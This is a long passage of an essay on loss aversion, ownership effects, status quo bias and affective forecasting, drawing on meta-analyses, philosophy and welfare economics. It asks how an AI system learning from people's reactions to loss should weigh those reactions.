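Most of the evidence on λ comes from bets. In 2018 Gal and Derek Rucker argued that this evidence does not support a general rule that losses weigh more than gains, since the result depends heavily on the situation and sometimes goes the other way. Collins (2019) reached a similar view in *The case against loss aversion*. He thinks loss aversion appears mainly when the stakes are substantial and turning down the bet is not the status quo.

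People may not be loss averse when the stakes are small. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an atlas of replications, describes work by Zeif and Yechiam (2022), who reproduced an earlier finding of loss aversion when they used the original method. But in five further studies with 2,001 people, where gains and losses were symmetrical, they found no loss aversion for small amounts.

Prospect theory as a whole has held up better. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated the choices from the original 1979 paper with 4,098 people in 19 countries, and most of the results replicated. But most of those choices were between two gains or between two losses. In a choice between two losses, λ multiplies the value of both options and cancels out. The replication is therefore strong evidence for other parts of the theory, such as its account of how people treat probabilities, but weak evidence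 about λ.

The largest meta-analysis of λ, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), combined 607 estimates from 150 articles. It put the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Individual studies differed much more. *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2018) arrived at only 1.31. If curvature is ignored, people need to win about $196 to make up for an equal chance of losing $100 by the first estimate, but only $131 by the second.

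According to the working version of the larger study, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), Walasek and colleagues used only published experiments on bets with both gains and losses, and only those with raw data available. That left 19 estimates from 17 articles. Instead of using the original calculations, they fitted one model to all the data. Brown and colleagues kept the λ that each article reported, whatever its method, and included stock prices, game shows and field experiments. Their sample is far broader, but their results also depend on the original researchers' choices. In their sample, λ was about 0.27 lower in unpublished papers than in published ones, although the difference was not statistically significant.

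Results also depend on who is tested. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, offered people an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. This bet loses money on average, so someone who dislikes losses should refuse it. In a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, 60% accepted, compared with 28% of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists who predicted the results were nearly right about the students but expected only 30% of the public to accept. The public did not simply enjoy gambling, since only 39% preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90.

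Across three representative samples, about half of people were loss tolerant, meaning that their λ was below 1. Some earlier studies had little chance of finding such people. One offered participants 56 lotteries, none with a negative average payout, so nobody could accept a bad bet.

More recent work also found no single number that fits everybody. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers. On average, the results fit prospect theory's account of diminishing sensitivity, but the estimates also varied systematically with how researchers asked the questions. *A Meta-analysis of Age-related effect on Loss Aversion* (Gupta and Mukherjee) pooled seven studies and found small age effects that changed with the method of analysis.

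### Two prices from the same person

If owning a thing doubled the price each person put on it, the people who offered the most to buy it would also demand the most to sell it, and a researcher could correct a selling price by halving it. Most experiments cannot test this because each participant either buys or sells, but does not do both.

In a 2023 study, Chapman and colleagues asked 4,000 American adults to give both buying and selling prices for items including a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 10,000 points (about $10) or nothing. The researchers trained participants beforehand, checked that they understood, and paid them according to some of their answers.

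On average, people showed the usual gap, demanding 90% of a ticket's expected payout to sell it and offering 68% to buy it. But only 58% of people had a higher selling price than buying price. Another 12% gave equal prices, and 30% would have paid more for a ticket than they would have accepted for it. Because the price lists moved in steps, the true share of this last group could be as low as 15%. The mean ratio of selling price to buying price was 2.07, but the median was only 1.18, because a minority had very large gaps.

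The two prices, WTA and WTP, were almost unrelated. After correction for measurement error, their correlation was −0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. People who demanded a high price for one ticket usually demanded a high price for the other, so careless answers are not a good explanation. The correlation was higher, at 0.32, among the 5% with the best scores on a short intelligence test. Earlier, much smaller studies give a combined correlation of 0.13.

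Loss aversion didn't explain who had a large gap. The researchers used bets to measure it in three ways, and none of the measures had the positive relationship with the gap that the theory predicts. Some other teams have found that relationship, including one that studied a physical object and a non-student sample in Germany, so the question is still open. But it would be risky to measure someone's loss aversion with a few coin-toss bets and then use it to correct the price they put on their garden.

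Lottery tickets, however, are unusual because everybody wants them for the money, and people differ mainly in how they feel about risk. Some people care a great deal about a park or a piano and others not at all, which would probably move their buying and selling prices up or down together. The result also compares different people, not different things owned by one person. Even if buying and selling prices for a ticket are unrelated across people, each person would still set both prices higher for a car than for a mug.

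### How much of a price comes from ownership

In the two experiments with choosers, choosers' prices were 56% and 50% lower than sellers' prices, so roughly half of what a mug owner demanded came from having the mug. For the lottery tickets, the average gap was about a quarter of the selling price. For tokens it was close to zero, and for mugs after Plott and Zeiler's training it was too small to detect.

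Selling prices can mislead an AI system about which things a person values more when ownership accounts for a larger share of some prices than of others. If ownership accounted for half of every price, the order of the prices would be the same without it, and a system often needs only the order. Suppose a woman demands £60 for her coat and £50 for a £50 gift voucher that she can spend anywhere. Her prices suggest that she values the coat more. But if half of the coat's price comes from ownership and none of the voucher's does, she would choose the voucher if she had neither. A system that learned from her selling prices would protect the coat over the voucher, which would be a mistake unless her present attachment to the coat should count in its own right.

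Dividing by λ does not solve this. Dividing the £3,000 price for the park by the average λ from Brown and colleagues gives about £1,535, and using the average from Walasek and colleagues gives £2,290. Both averages come from bets, and Brown and colleagues excluded studies of WTA and WTP. About half of Americans may also have a λ below 1, and dividing by it would raise their price.

It isn't clear whether the selling price or the buying price should be corrected. In Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's widely used version of the theory, a person selling a lottery ticket asks for its average payout, and loss aversion affects only the buyer, who offers too little. Sellers' prices in the American survey were closer to the average payout than buyers' prices were, which fits the theory, although a cautious person might reasonably value a risky ticket at less than its average payout.

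Developers could not avoid these problems by asking a language model for prices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports tests in which several models gave the lowest price they would accept and the highest they would pay for the same consumer goods. With neutral wording, every model's selling prices were lower than its buying prices, the opposite of the usual human result. The models included versions of Qwen3 and Olmo3 with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

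The chooser design is a better remedy because it estimates the effect of ownership directly for the thing in question. A surveyor could ask residents of a similar street without a park to choose between getting one and receiving a yearly payment. If they switched to the money at £1,200, the other £1,800 of the woman's £3,000 would seem to come from already having the park. But some of that £1,800 could reflect what she had learned about the park's value by living opposite it, and the two prices alone would not show how much. This was less of a problem with the mugs, because their owners had held them for only a few minutes and knew little that the choosers didn't.

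## Is the extra weight on losses a mistake or part of what people value?

Suppose a researcher established that £1,800 of the woman's £3,000 price for the park came only from already having it. That £1,800 could be a bias, which an AI system should subtract before working out what she values. Or it may express her attachment to this particular park, and subtracting it would discard part of what the system is supposed to learn. The same prices fit both views, so the dispute is partly about what people have good reason to want.

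### Two tests for status quo bias

In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They think loss aversion is one of its sources. Most changes bring both gains and losses, so people who give losses extra weight will reject some changes that would do more good than harm.

One example is a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Everyone chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including the one they already had. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% kept it and only 5.7% picked the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% kept it and only 5.8% picked the reliable service that the other group had. Some households may have adapted to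 what they had, perhaps by buying a generator, but that is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The reversal test applies to people who think that changing some quantity in one direction would make things worse. If they think that changing it in the opposite direction would also make things worse, they must believe that the present amount is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few amounts can be better than everything near them, so they need to explain why the present amount is one of them. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

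Suppose residents oppose cutting a park from ten acres to nine to make room for a bus lane. A pollster then asks whether they would give up an existing bus lane to gain an eleventh acre. If they reject that too, their answers imply that ten acres is the best balance between parkland and bus lanes, even though that size may have been chosen long ago for reasons nobody remembers.

The residents might have a good answer, because moving kerbs and bus stops could cost more than either change is worth. Bostrom and Ord accept such transition costs as a reason to leave things alone. They also accept that some changes are too risky, and that evolution has probably settled on a good ratio of heart size to body size. They would not expect everyone to benefit from being four inches taller, since clothes and buildings suit people's present heights.

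People can easily exaggerate such costs, so they propose a second test, called the double reversal test. Their main example is a safe treatment that would make everyone more intelligent. Many people expect this to turn out badly, since we might get bored more easily or invent deadlier weapons, but few would want to make everyone less intelligent.

Suppose average intelligence is 100 on some scale. A poison gets into the water supply and will lower the average by 5 for as long as it remains there. A gene therapy can permanently raise the average by 5. Most people would presumably accept the therapy, which keeps the average at 100. Many years later, the poison is about to clear, and the average will rise to 105 if nobody acts. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to keep the average at 100. If letting it rise is better, even after considering the burdens and risks of adjusting,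 then using the therapy would probably have been good even without the poison.

The example works because "the status quo" can mean the present level or what happens if nobody acts. People defend the present level when the poison arrives and accept a new level when it leaves. Bostrom and Ord allow that altering people's genes may be morally different from declining to poison them, but they think the expected consequences are nearly the same.

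These tests are less useful for many of the losses that matter here because they apply only to quantities that can go up or down. Swapping one park for a better one across town is not a change in such a quantity. Bostrom and Ord also concede that people who refuse to trade a mug may have become attached to it, and that this attachment may not be irrational. Their argument is about judgements of what would be best overall. People's feelings about a change count among its consequences, but the person judging can still overestimate those feelings.

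### Reasons to keep what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) illustrate this with Michelangelo's *David* in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed the statue and used its rare material to make a slightly more beautiful one of Eve. Someone who cared only about the amount of beauty in the world would want the swap. Cohen would object that this treats *David* as valuable only for the beauty it contains. In his view, people should value the statue itself, which partly means wanting it to continue to exist.

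Cohen calls this *particular value*, and distinguishes it from *personal value*, which a thing has because of its relation to someone. For example, a woman may value her wedding dress because she wore it at her wedding, even if thousands of other dresses are just as good. According to Pugh and colleagues, Cohen thinks that a large enough improvement can justify replacing something with either kind of value, and that justice always overrides the bias, though people should still regret what they lost.

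Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses Cohen's principle to argue that preferring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. Nebel defines status quo bias as a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, whether or not that preference is reasonable. Bostrom and Ord include irrationality in their definition.

Economists often criticise a preference only if it rests on poor information or draws an arbitrary distinction. Nebel thinks neither criticism applies to status quo bias in general. In some experiments, people favoured the status quo even though they knew just as much about the alternatives. Caring more about what exists now also seems no more arbitrary than caring more about oneself, which few economists call irrational. So anyone who condemns the bias needs a view about which things are worth wanting, and Cohen's is one of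 the possible views.

If Cohen is right, people have a reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, but no similar reason to favor a replacement that doesn't exist yet. Somebody could then prefer x to y while x exists, and y to x while y exists, without contradicting themselves at any one time. People could also answer the reversal test by saying that either raising or lowering human intelligence would damage a valuable way of life. Nebel considers this only a partial defense, because the benefits of greater intelligence might still outweigh the damage.

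In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children, and Job later has ten more. Nebel thinks that Job still has reason to regret losing the first ones, however good the new family is. At the other extreme, Nebel imagines a genie who offers to make Britain drive on the right, with no accidents or costs. Many people would see no reason to refuse, since driving on the left isn't precious in itself. New Coke may lie somewhere in between. In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its original drink with a sweeter one that had done better in blind tastings, and customers objected to losing the old one. Nebel doubts that the original recipe was valuable for its own sake, but allows that some people may have seen it as part of their culture.

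Nebel also warns against using the principle to excuse injustice. A woman whose husband dominates her may come to prefer her situation because she cannot expect anything else. Nebel explains that being dominated gives her strong reasons not to want that situation, whatever she now prefers. A system could not learn this solely from her reaction to losing her present life.

### Objections to conserving value

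*Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post, objects that Cohen has turned a bias into a principle. People are known to favour the status quo irrationally, so we would expect his examples to appeal to them even if he were wrong. This is a good reason to distrust the statue example. It is less persuasive about Job, because most people would not, on reflection, regard his grief for his first children as an error.

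Another objection is that the replacement may not be as good as the original. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that someone who wants to maximise value can count historical significance as part of a thing's value. A new statue would lack the centuries during which people admired *David*. Pugh and colleagues support this with a case in which Michelangelo has just finished *Eve*, without harming *David*, and immediately thinks of a better statue that he could make from the same material. Destroying *Eve* seems much less objectionable than destroying *David*, although *Eve* also exists and is beautiful. Our reluctance to replace *David* therefore seems to depend more on its history than on the fact that it exists.

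If so, much of the woman's £1,800 could reflect what happened in her park. This defence is much weaker for the mugs, because their owners had almost no history with them.

Trying to turn Cohen's view into a formula exposes a different problem. In a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, treats the bias as a bonus, Δ(x), that an existing thing x receives on top of its other value. A replacement y is then justified only if

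y − x > Δ(x)

Suppose a town hall is worth 100, two possible replacements are worth 110 and 120, and whichever building already exists gets a bonus of 15. The town should build the replacement worth 120, because it adds more than 15, but not the one worth 110. If the town builds the one worth 110 by mistake, that building gets the bonus, and the town should keep it because the better one would add only 10. If a researcher then asked residents about losing their town hall, the residents would defend the option that the town originally had the least reason to choose.

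Nebel would not necessarily find this absurd. People may reasonably be glad to have their actual partners and children, even if their lives would have gone better with others. Bader prefers to drop the bonus and say that existing things have a status that people should respect. Bader's view may be better philosophically, but it would be harder to turn into a reward model's score.

*Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021) argues that Cohen's principle also covers too much. Sandcastles can be valuable, but nobody has a reason to preserve one forever. Pleasant sensations are valuable too, yet people have no reason to hold on to one when a slightly better one is available. And if someone replaced Aristotle's lost book on comedy with a good forgery, Cohen's principle would give people a reason to keep the forgery but none to recover the original.

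Scheffler's version of the principle applies only to valuable things that people actually value. This helps with pleasures, because people are not attached to a particular tingle as they are to a friend. It also makes loss reactions more important, since the attachment they reveal is part of the reason to preserve the thing. But Nebel thinks it covers too little, because people have a reason not to destroy a distant wilderness even if nobody has seen it or would miss it.

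Nebel himself proposes preserving things that are worth caring about for their own sake, when continuing to exist is good for them. The proposal clearly applies to people. Whether it applies to a friendship, a statue or a park depends on whether things can go well or badly for them, which many philosophers doubt. It does not apply to pleasure, because pleasure is good for the person who feels it rather than for the pleasure itself.

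These versions disagree about parks and sandcastles, but they agree on enough cases to rule out correcting every loss in the same way. Extra weight is easy to defend for the loss of a friend, but not for the loss of a pleasant sensation or a banknote. A system would treat friends as replaceable if it removed the extra weight from every loss, and would overvalue ordinary objects such as mugs if it kept all of it.

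### The experience machine

In a thought experiment from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick treated a refusal to give something up as evidence of a deep value. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. They would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. If they cared only about how their lives felt, they would have no reason to refuse, so he concluded that they also value something else, such as contact with reality.

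People who refuse to plug into an experience machine might do so because of status quo bias, since plugging in also means losing the life they have. *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (de Brigard, 2010) tests this by reversing the situation. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to the door, explains that the person's whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether they would like to be unplugged.

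*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports that 87% of participants in De Brigard's study preferred to stay in the machine when their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% did when it was the life of a millionaire in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that it would be wrong to treat people's usual refusal to enter the machine as evidence that they value being in touch with reality.

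That conclusion is too strong. Reversing the situation makes status quo bias favour the machine instead of removing the bias. Half of the participants chose Monaco despite this bias, though the money may have attracted some of them. Those who stayed may also have had reasons that Cohen would respect, because leaving would mean losing everyone they had ever known. A later chapter by De Brigard, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), mentions users of the virtual world Second Life who find meaning in what they do there. That suggests people can become attached to a simulated life, which is different from preferring it only because they already have it.

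Dan Weijers tried to avoid favouring either side by asking about a stranger called Boris. As Rowland describes the scenario, Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in the experience machine and half in reality, and nearly all of his best experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other for the rest of his life and will not remember choosing. Weijers asked participants to ignore the effects on Boris's family and consider only what was best for Boris. Of 82 people, 54.5% picked the machine. When Weijers gave Nozick's original version to 79 people, only 16% said they would plug in.

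But life in the machine was also far more enjoyable for Boris, so those who picked it may still have valued reality and thought the pleasure mattered more. Rowland therefore changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. This time, 73 of 81 people chose the real life. Of the other eight, seven gave explanations showing they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Only one of the 73 said that it made no difference.

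| Survey | Who chooses, and the real life on offer | Picked the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, original version | Participant, present life | 16% |
| De Brigard | Participant, already in the machine; prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Participant, already in the machine; millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, stranger | Boris; much less enjoyable life | 54.5% |
| Rowland, stranger | Boris; equally enjoyable life | 10% |

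These surveys weaken Nozick's inference without refuting it. Most people refuse his offer, but the refusal rate overstates how many would put reality ahead of much greater pleasure. Fewer than half chose reality for Boris, who had no settled life to lose in either reality or the machine. Weijers changed several details at once, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from status quo bias. Rowland's result suggests that nearly everyone gives reality some weight, but possibly very little, because any preference for reality would be enough to break a tie.

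A researcher could use the same method for ordinary losses by asking what would be best for someone who does not have the thing yet. This would reduce the effect of already having it, but it would also remove attachments that may deserve to count. People answering the question about Boris were told to ignore his family and friends. That is reasonable for testing a theory of well-being, but it would be a poor way to find out what Boris would miss.

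### How welfare economics treats the disagreement

Economists who judge policies usually assume that what people choose is good for them, but this assumption fails when a person makes opposite choices depending on how the options are presented. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule under which one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. The rule does not rank two options if the choice between them changes with circumstances that should not affect what is good for the person.

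Suppose the woman opposite the park would demand at least £3,000 a year to give it up, but would have chosen the money at £1,200 or more if she had been choosing between the two from the start. Whether or not she already has the park, she prefers it to £1,000 a year and prefers £3,500 a year to it. At £2,000, her preference depends on whether she already has the park, so the rule does not rank the two options.

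Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to set aside a choice if there is separate evidence that the person misunderstood it. If training showed that the woman had been haggling, and her price fell to £2,200, the range in which their method gives no verdict would shrink to between £1,200 and £2,200. But attachment is not a misunderstanding, so the gap would remain if she understood the question and loved the park.

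Other economists have asked what the best policy would be under each answer. In *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (2022), Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck consider default options, such as the pension contribution that an employer sets for workers who don't choose one. Many workers keep the default, and the best policy depends on why. If switching is a real burden to them, a good default is one that few people would want to change. If they are making a mistake, it may be better to push them into choosing for themselves.

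In *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence* (2023), Reck and Arthur Seibold work out how changes in prices and reference points affect welfare, depending on whether the feeling of loss is part of welfare or only distorts people's choices. They apply their analysis to retirement in Germany, where many people treat the official retirement age as a reference point.

The dispute over the park can be reduced to one number. Let π be the share of the woman's extra £1,800 that should count, from 0 if all of it is bias to 1 if all of it reflects something she has reason to care about. Then

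yearly cost of losing the park = £1,200 + π × £1,800

Suppose every household on the street is like hers, and the bus depot would bring other people benefits worth £2,000 a year for each household that loses the park. If π is 0, closing the park produces a net gain of £800 per household. If π is 1, it produces a net loss of £1,000. The break-even point is a π of about 0.44, so the city only needs to judge whether more or less than that share of the extra weight should count. If the depot's benefits were £3,500 per household, closing the park would produce a net gain for every value of π, and if they were £1,000, it would always produce a net loss.

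The best time to close the park also depends on π. The city could announce the closure now but wait to carry it out until the current residents have moved away. People who moved in after the announcement would not have counted on keeping the park, so they might lose only the £1,200. If π is 1, waiting turns a yearly loss of £1,000 per household into an eventual gain of £800. If π is 0, waiting has no benefit and gives up £800 per household for every year of delay.

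This calculation includes the residents' attachment but leaves out part of what Cohen defends. If the park has particular value, there is a reason to keep it that does not depend on anyone's feelings and would remain after everyone who loved the park had moved away. A system that learned only from the newcomers' reactions would have no evidence of that reason.

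## Predicted losses and felt losses

Losing things hurts, which is one reason to count the extra weight people put on losses. If the woman opposite the park would be miserable without it, part of her £3,000 may be fair compensation for the misery. But she named her price while she still had the park, so it depends partly on her forecast of how she would feel. If she overestimated her misery, the price may be too high.

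In affective forecasts like hers, people often overestimate how strong or how lasting a feeling will be. Psychologists call this tendency the impact bias. They have found it for good events too, but it is usually clearer for bad ones.

### Why people expect losses to hurt so much

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) lists six reasons why people might overestimate how long a feeling will last. For instance, they may picture the wrong event, or exaggerate to brace themselves. Two of the others are especially relevant to loss.

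Focalism means thinking only about the event in question. When the woman imagines a year without the park, she pictures the bus depot but not the new job, the leaking roof or the family wedding that will also occupy her that year.

Immune neglect means overlooking one's own capacity to rationalise. People who lose something tend to find reasons why it wasn't so good, or why life is better without it. They mostly do this without noticing, so they don't allow for it when predicting how they will feel. People don't need to rationalise away good moods, so immune neglect should distort forecasts about bad events only, while focalism should distort forecasts about both good and bad events.

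Three of their studies compared predicted happiness with reported happiness, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Loss | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Break-up, about two months later | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| Refusal of tenure, over the next five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Defeat of one's candidate, a month later | 4.07 | 5.33 |

The first two rows compare one group's predictions with another group's feelings. Students who had never had a break-up made the predictions, and students who had recently had one reported their feelings. The second group was about as happy as the first (5.27), but some of them had presumably wanted the relationship to end. Hardly anyone wants to be refused tenure (a permanent university post), but only seven people in the sample had been refused it in the previous five years. Forecasts for the sixth to tenth years after the tenure decision were about right.

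The election study had a better design because the same people predicted their feelings and later reported them. Voters leaving a polling station in Texas in 1994 predicted how happy they would be a month after the election if their candidate for governor lost. Ann Richards lost to George W. Bush, and a month later her supporters were no less happy than before. Their opinion of Bush had also risen, from 2.93 to 3.60 out of 7, although he had not yet taken office and they had not expected to change their minds. The researchers could reach only 25 of the original 57 voters for the follow-up, and those 25 included Bush's supporters.

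The change of opinion fits immune neglect, but it also makes felt losses harder to use as evidence of what people value. Richards's supporters may have felt better partly because they had changed their view of what they had lost. We can't tell from the study which of their two opinions was better.

### Two gambling experiments

In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006) asked whether the same mistake explains loss aversion. If losing $100 would be very distressing and winning $200 only slightly pleasant, someone who refuses to toss a coin for those amounts is protecting their happiness. But if the win would please them at least as much as the loss would hurt, refusing gives up money on average without making them any happier.

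In the first experiment, 54 people took part in a game about guessing how a computer would rank the four suits of playing cards. Some received $5 and played 44 rounds, which the researchers had arranged so that each player finished either $4 up or $4 down. These players then rated their happiness every 30 seconds for two minutes. The others watched the computer play a winning or losing game and predicted how they would have felt.

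The forecasters expected losing to change their mood more than winning would. The actual losers were much less unhappy than the forecasters had predicted, by more than 0.9 standard deviations at each point. Forecasters also overestimated the pleasure of winning, but less clearly. Among the people who actually played, the winners were not significantly happier than the losers, but the two groups together had only 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

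The second experiment used a plainly favourable bet. In a pretest, the researchers gave 21 people $5 and offered them a coin toss that would win them another $5 or lose them $5 or less. On average, they were willing to risk only $1.86, and 16 of the 21 refused to risk $3.

Another 51 students received $5 and learned that they would win $5 more or lose $3 on a coin toss. Each predicted how they would feel after either result, immediately and ten minutes later. They expected losing $3 to affect them more than winning $5. After the toss, the winners felt about as happy as they had predicted. The losers felt better at both times than they had predicted.

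Kermer and colleagues also asked the last 27 students what they expected to be thinking about ten minutes later. Among the dozen or so who lost, about 63% had predicted disappointment, but only 29% reported it. About 42% had expected to think about the $2 they would still have, and 75% did. Some had therefore failed to predict a reason to feel less disappointed, although it was available to them from the start.

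One objection is that the students were gambling with someone else's money. Kermer and colleagues reply that people quickly treat a gift as their own, as the mug owners did, and that the students themselves expected the loss to hurt. They accept that the $5 made the loss easy to rationalise, but argue that the students didn't foresee how much they would use this consolation. They also grant that some losses hurt more than equal gains please. Losing $7,500 might feel worse than winning $10,000 feels good, and people could still overestimate how bad the loss would feel.

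The experiments are therefore good evidence that people overestimate how bad small losses will feel. They are much weaker evidence that loss aversion in general is only a forecasting error, because they did not involve large losses, such as losing a home or a friend. People may also avoid a loss for reasons unrelated to their mood, such as needing the money.

### Investors in the financial crisis

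Larger losses of people's own money are a harder test. Merkle (2020), in *Financial Loss Aversion Illusion*, surveyed 617 clients of a British stockbroker every three months between 2008 and 2010, when share prices rose and fell sharply. The clients used a seven-point scale, from "extremely bad" to "extremely good", to rate the returns they expected over the next three months and those they had received over the last three. They also estimated both as percentages.

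Merkle then calculated how much the rating changed for each percentage point of loss and of gain. The ratio of the first rate to the second is λ, the loss-aversion coefficient. In the simplest version of the analysis, an expected loss of 5% lowered the rating by 0.37 points and an expected gain of 5% raised it by 0.18, so λ was 2.11. For returns that investors had already experienced, the loss lowered the rating by 0.33 and the gain raised it by 0.26, so λ was 1.28. Across several versions, λ was about 2.2 for expected returns and 1.2 for experienced ones, and the value for experienced returns was not reliably different from 1.

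Once Merkle put both sets of ratings on a common scale, the change in λ came mainly from losses. From the raw slopes, it might seem to come more from gains feeling better than expected than from losses feeling milder, but the ratings of past returns were more spread out.

These estimates describe the group, not individual investors. Only about 8% of the forecasts were for a loss, so the first λ depends heavily on the most pessimistic clients, who may also have been the most loss averse. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% intervals of 1.40 to 2.82 and 0.90 to 1.66 in the simplest version. In a separate sample that Merkle used to check the method, λ was 3.99 for anticipated returns and 1.99 for experienced ones, so a loss still had about twice the effect of a gain after it had happened. The finding that anticipation roughly doubles the weight of a loss is therefore more consistent than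 the finding that the extra weight disappears once the loss has happened.

Experience helped a little. Investors who had just lost money showed less loss aversion in their next forecasts, but the effect soon wore off.

### A dispute about the questions

In a typical forecasting study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and say how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Later, the researchers ask these people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that many people misread the first question as asking how they will feel about the event, because they have just imagined it.

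Suppose thinking about the closed park lowers the woman's mood by 4 points on a ten-point scale. If she expects to think about it half the time, she should forecast an average drop of 2 points. If she then thinks about it only a twentieth of the time, the average drop is 0.2 points. Her forecast would be ten times too large because of focalism, even though she was right about how much the thought hurts. But if she answered "4 points" because she thought the surveyor meant the moments when the park was on her mind, she made no forecasting error.

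Levine and colleagues tested this with 394 students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 US presidential election. McCain's supporters predicted that their happiness after an Obama victory would be about 3 out of 9, whether they were asked about their feelings in general or about the result. After the election, those who rated their general happiness were much happier than predicted, by 1.44 standard deviations, while those who rated their feelings about Obama's victory were almost exactly as unhappy as predicted.

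In a follow-up with 200 students, at least three quarters of those who got the general question said they thought it was about the election. The researchers also tested a clearer question on students waiting for an exam grade. Among those who did worse than they had hoped, predicted and actual happiness differed by 1.94 points on a nine-point scale with the usual wording. The gap fell to 0.63 when the researchers first asked how the students would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. So misunderstanding seems to explain much but not all of the bias in that study.

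Levine and colleagues then combined 84 earlier studies. People overestimated their feelings by an average of 0.80 standard deviations when researchers asked about their general feelings after a delay, and by close to zero when researchers asked about the event itself straight away.

In *The impact bias is alive and well*, Timothy Wilson and Gilbert (2013) objected that this analysis left out contrary studies, classified questions badly, miscoded some results and mixed in experiments designed to reduce the bias. By their recalculation, the overestimate for immediate questions about the event was 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies. They also offered other explanations for the new experiments. For example, people who expect an event to affect them strongly may be more likely to take a general question to be about that event.

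Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the bias was still larger for delayed general questions with those changes. They had also run an experiment on how to classify a short delay. People who read a summary of a news story about a child's death predicted that the full story would make them feel bad, at 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Others read the full story and averaged 4.33 immediately afterwards, which was not significantly lower. A group that first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93.

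Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness, but they disagree about how well people predict how strongly they will feel about the event when it is on their minds. Levine's group has the better evidence on elections and exam grades, because it varied the question and kept the event the same. But its classification of the older studies is open to doubt. For instance, it counted both gambling experiments as delayed, although the students in the second one rated their feelings right after the coin toss. The wording problem also doesn't explain the results from the British investors, who answered matching questions about their returns both times.

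### When a forecast is still evidence

People who answer a question such as "how bad would it be to lose this?" are making a prediction. So are healthy people asked about an illness, and people asked to rate an AI system's advice before anyone has followed it. A developer who treated these predictions as measurements of future suffering would usually overestimate that suffering.

Exaggerated predictions would do little harm if people exaggerated every loss equally and the system only had to rank losses. Suppose residents predict that losing their park, library and bus shelter would make them 8, 6 and 2 points worse off, and the real figures are 4, 3 and 1. The order is right, so a council with money to save only one of them would still save the park. But the council could go wrong when weighing a loss against a gain. If a swimming pool on the library's site would make residents 5 points better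 off, a council relying on their predictions would keep the library, even though they would be better off with the pool. People exaggerate gains too, but apparently less. Across the three studies of break-ups, tenure and the election, Gilbert and colleagues found a substantial bias for bad outcomes (a correlation of about 0.4) and a small one for good outcomes (0.02 to 0.12).

The evidence that people rank losses correctly is mixed. In the 2008 election study, the correlation between predicted and actual feelings was 0.89 when the later question was about the result, but only 0.30 when it was about happiness in general. The 0.89 is partly due to combining supporters of both sides, since people can easily predict whether they will be pleased with the result. For exam grades, the correlation was only 0.31 even when both questions were about the grade. "Lower than expected" covered everything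 from a slight disappointment to a fail, which would have made accurate forecasts harder. Levine and colleagues also cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Mathieu and Gosling, which found an average correlation of 0.28 across 16 studies.

These correlations show how well forecasts distinguish people who will be very upset by an event from people who will mind it less. But a system protecting one person's interests needs to know which of several losses that person would mind most. Someone could be a poor judge of how they compare with other people and still know that they would miss their sister more than their car. None of these studies had the same people predict how they would feel about several losses and then go through them all.

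That ranking may also contain mistakes. In later experiments in the same paper, Gilbert and colleagues varied how easy it was to explain bad news away. In one, students imagined or received an unflattering personality assessment from either a fallible computer program or a team of skilled clinicians. Across these experiments, forecasters expected to feel equally bad for equally long whether or not the news would be easy to dismiss. So they would rate two losses the same even when the losses would feel quite different.

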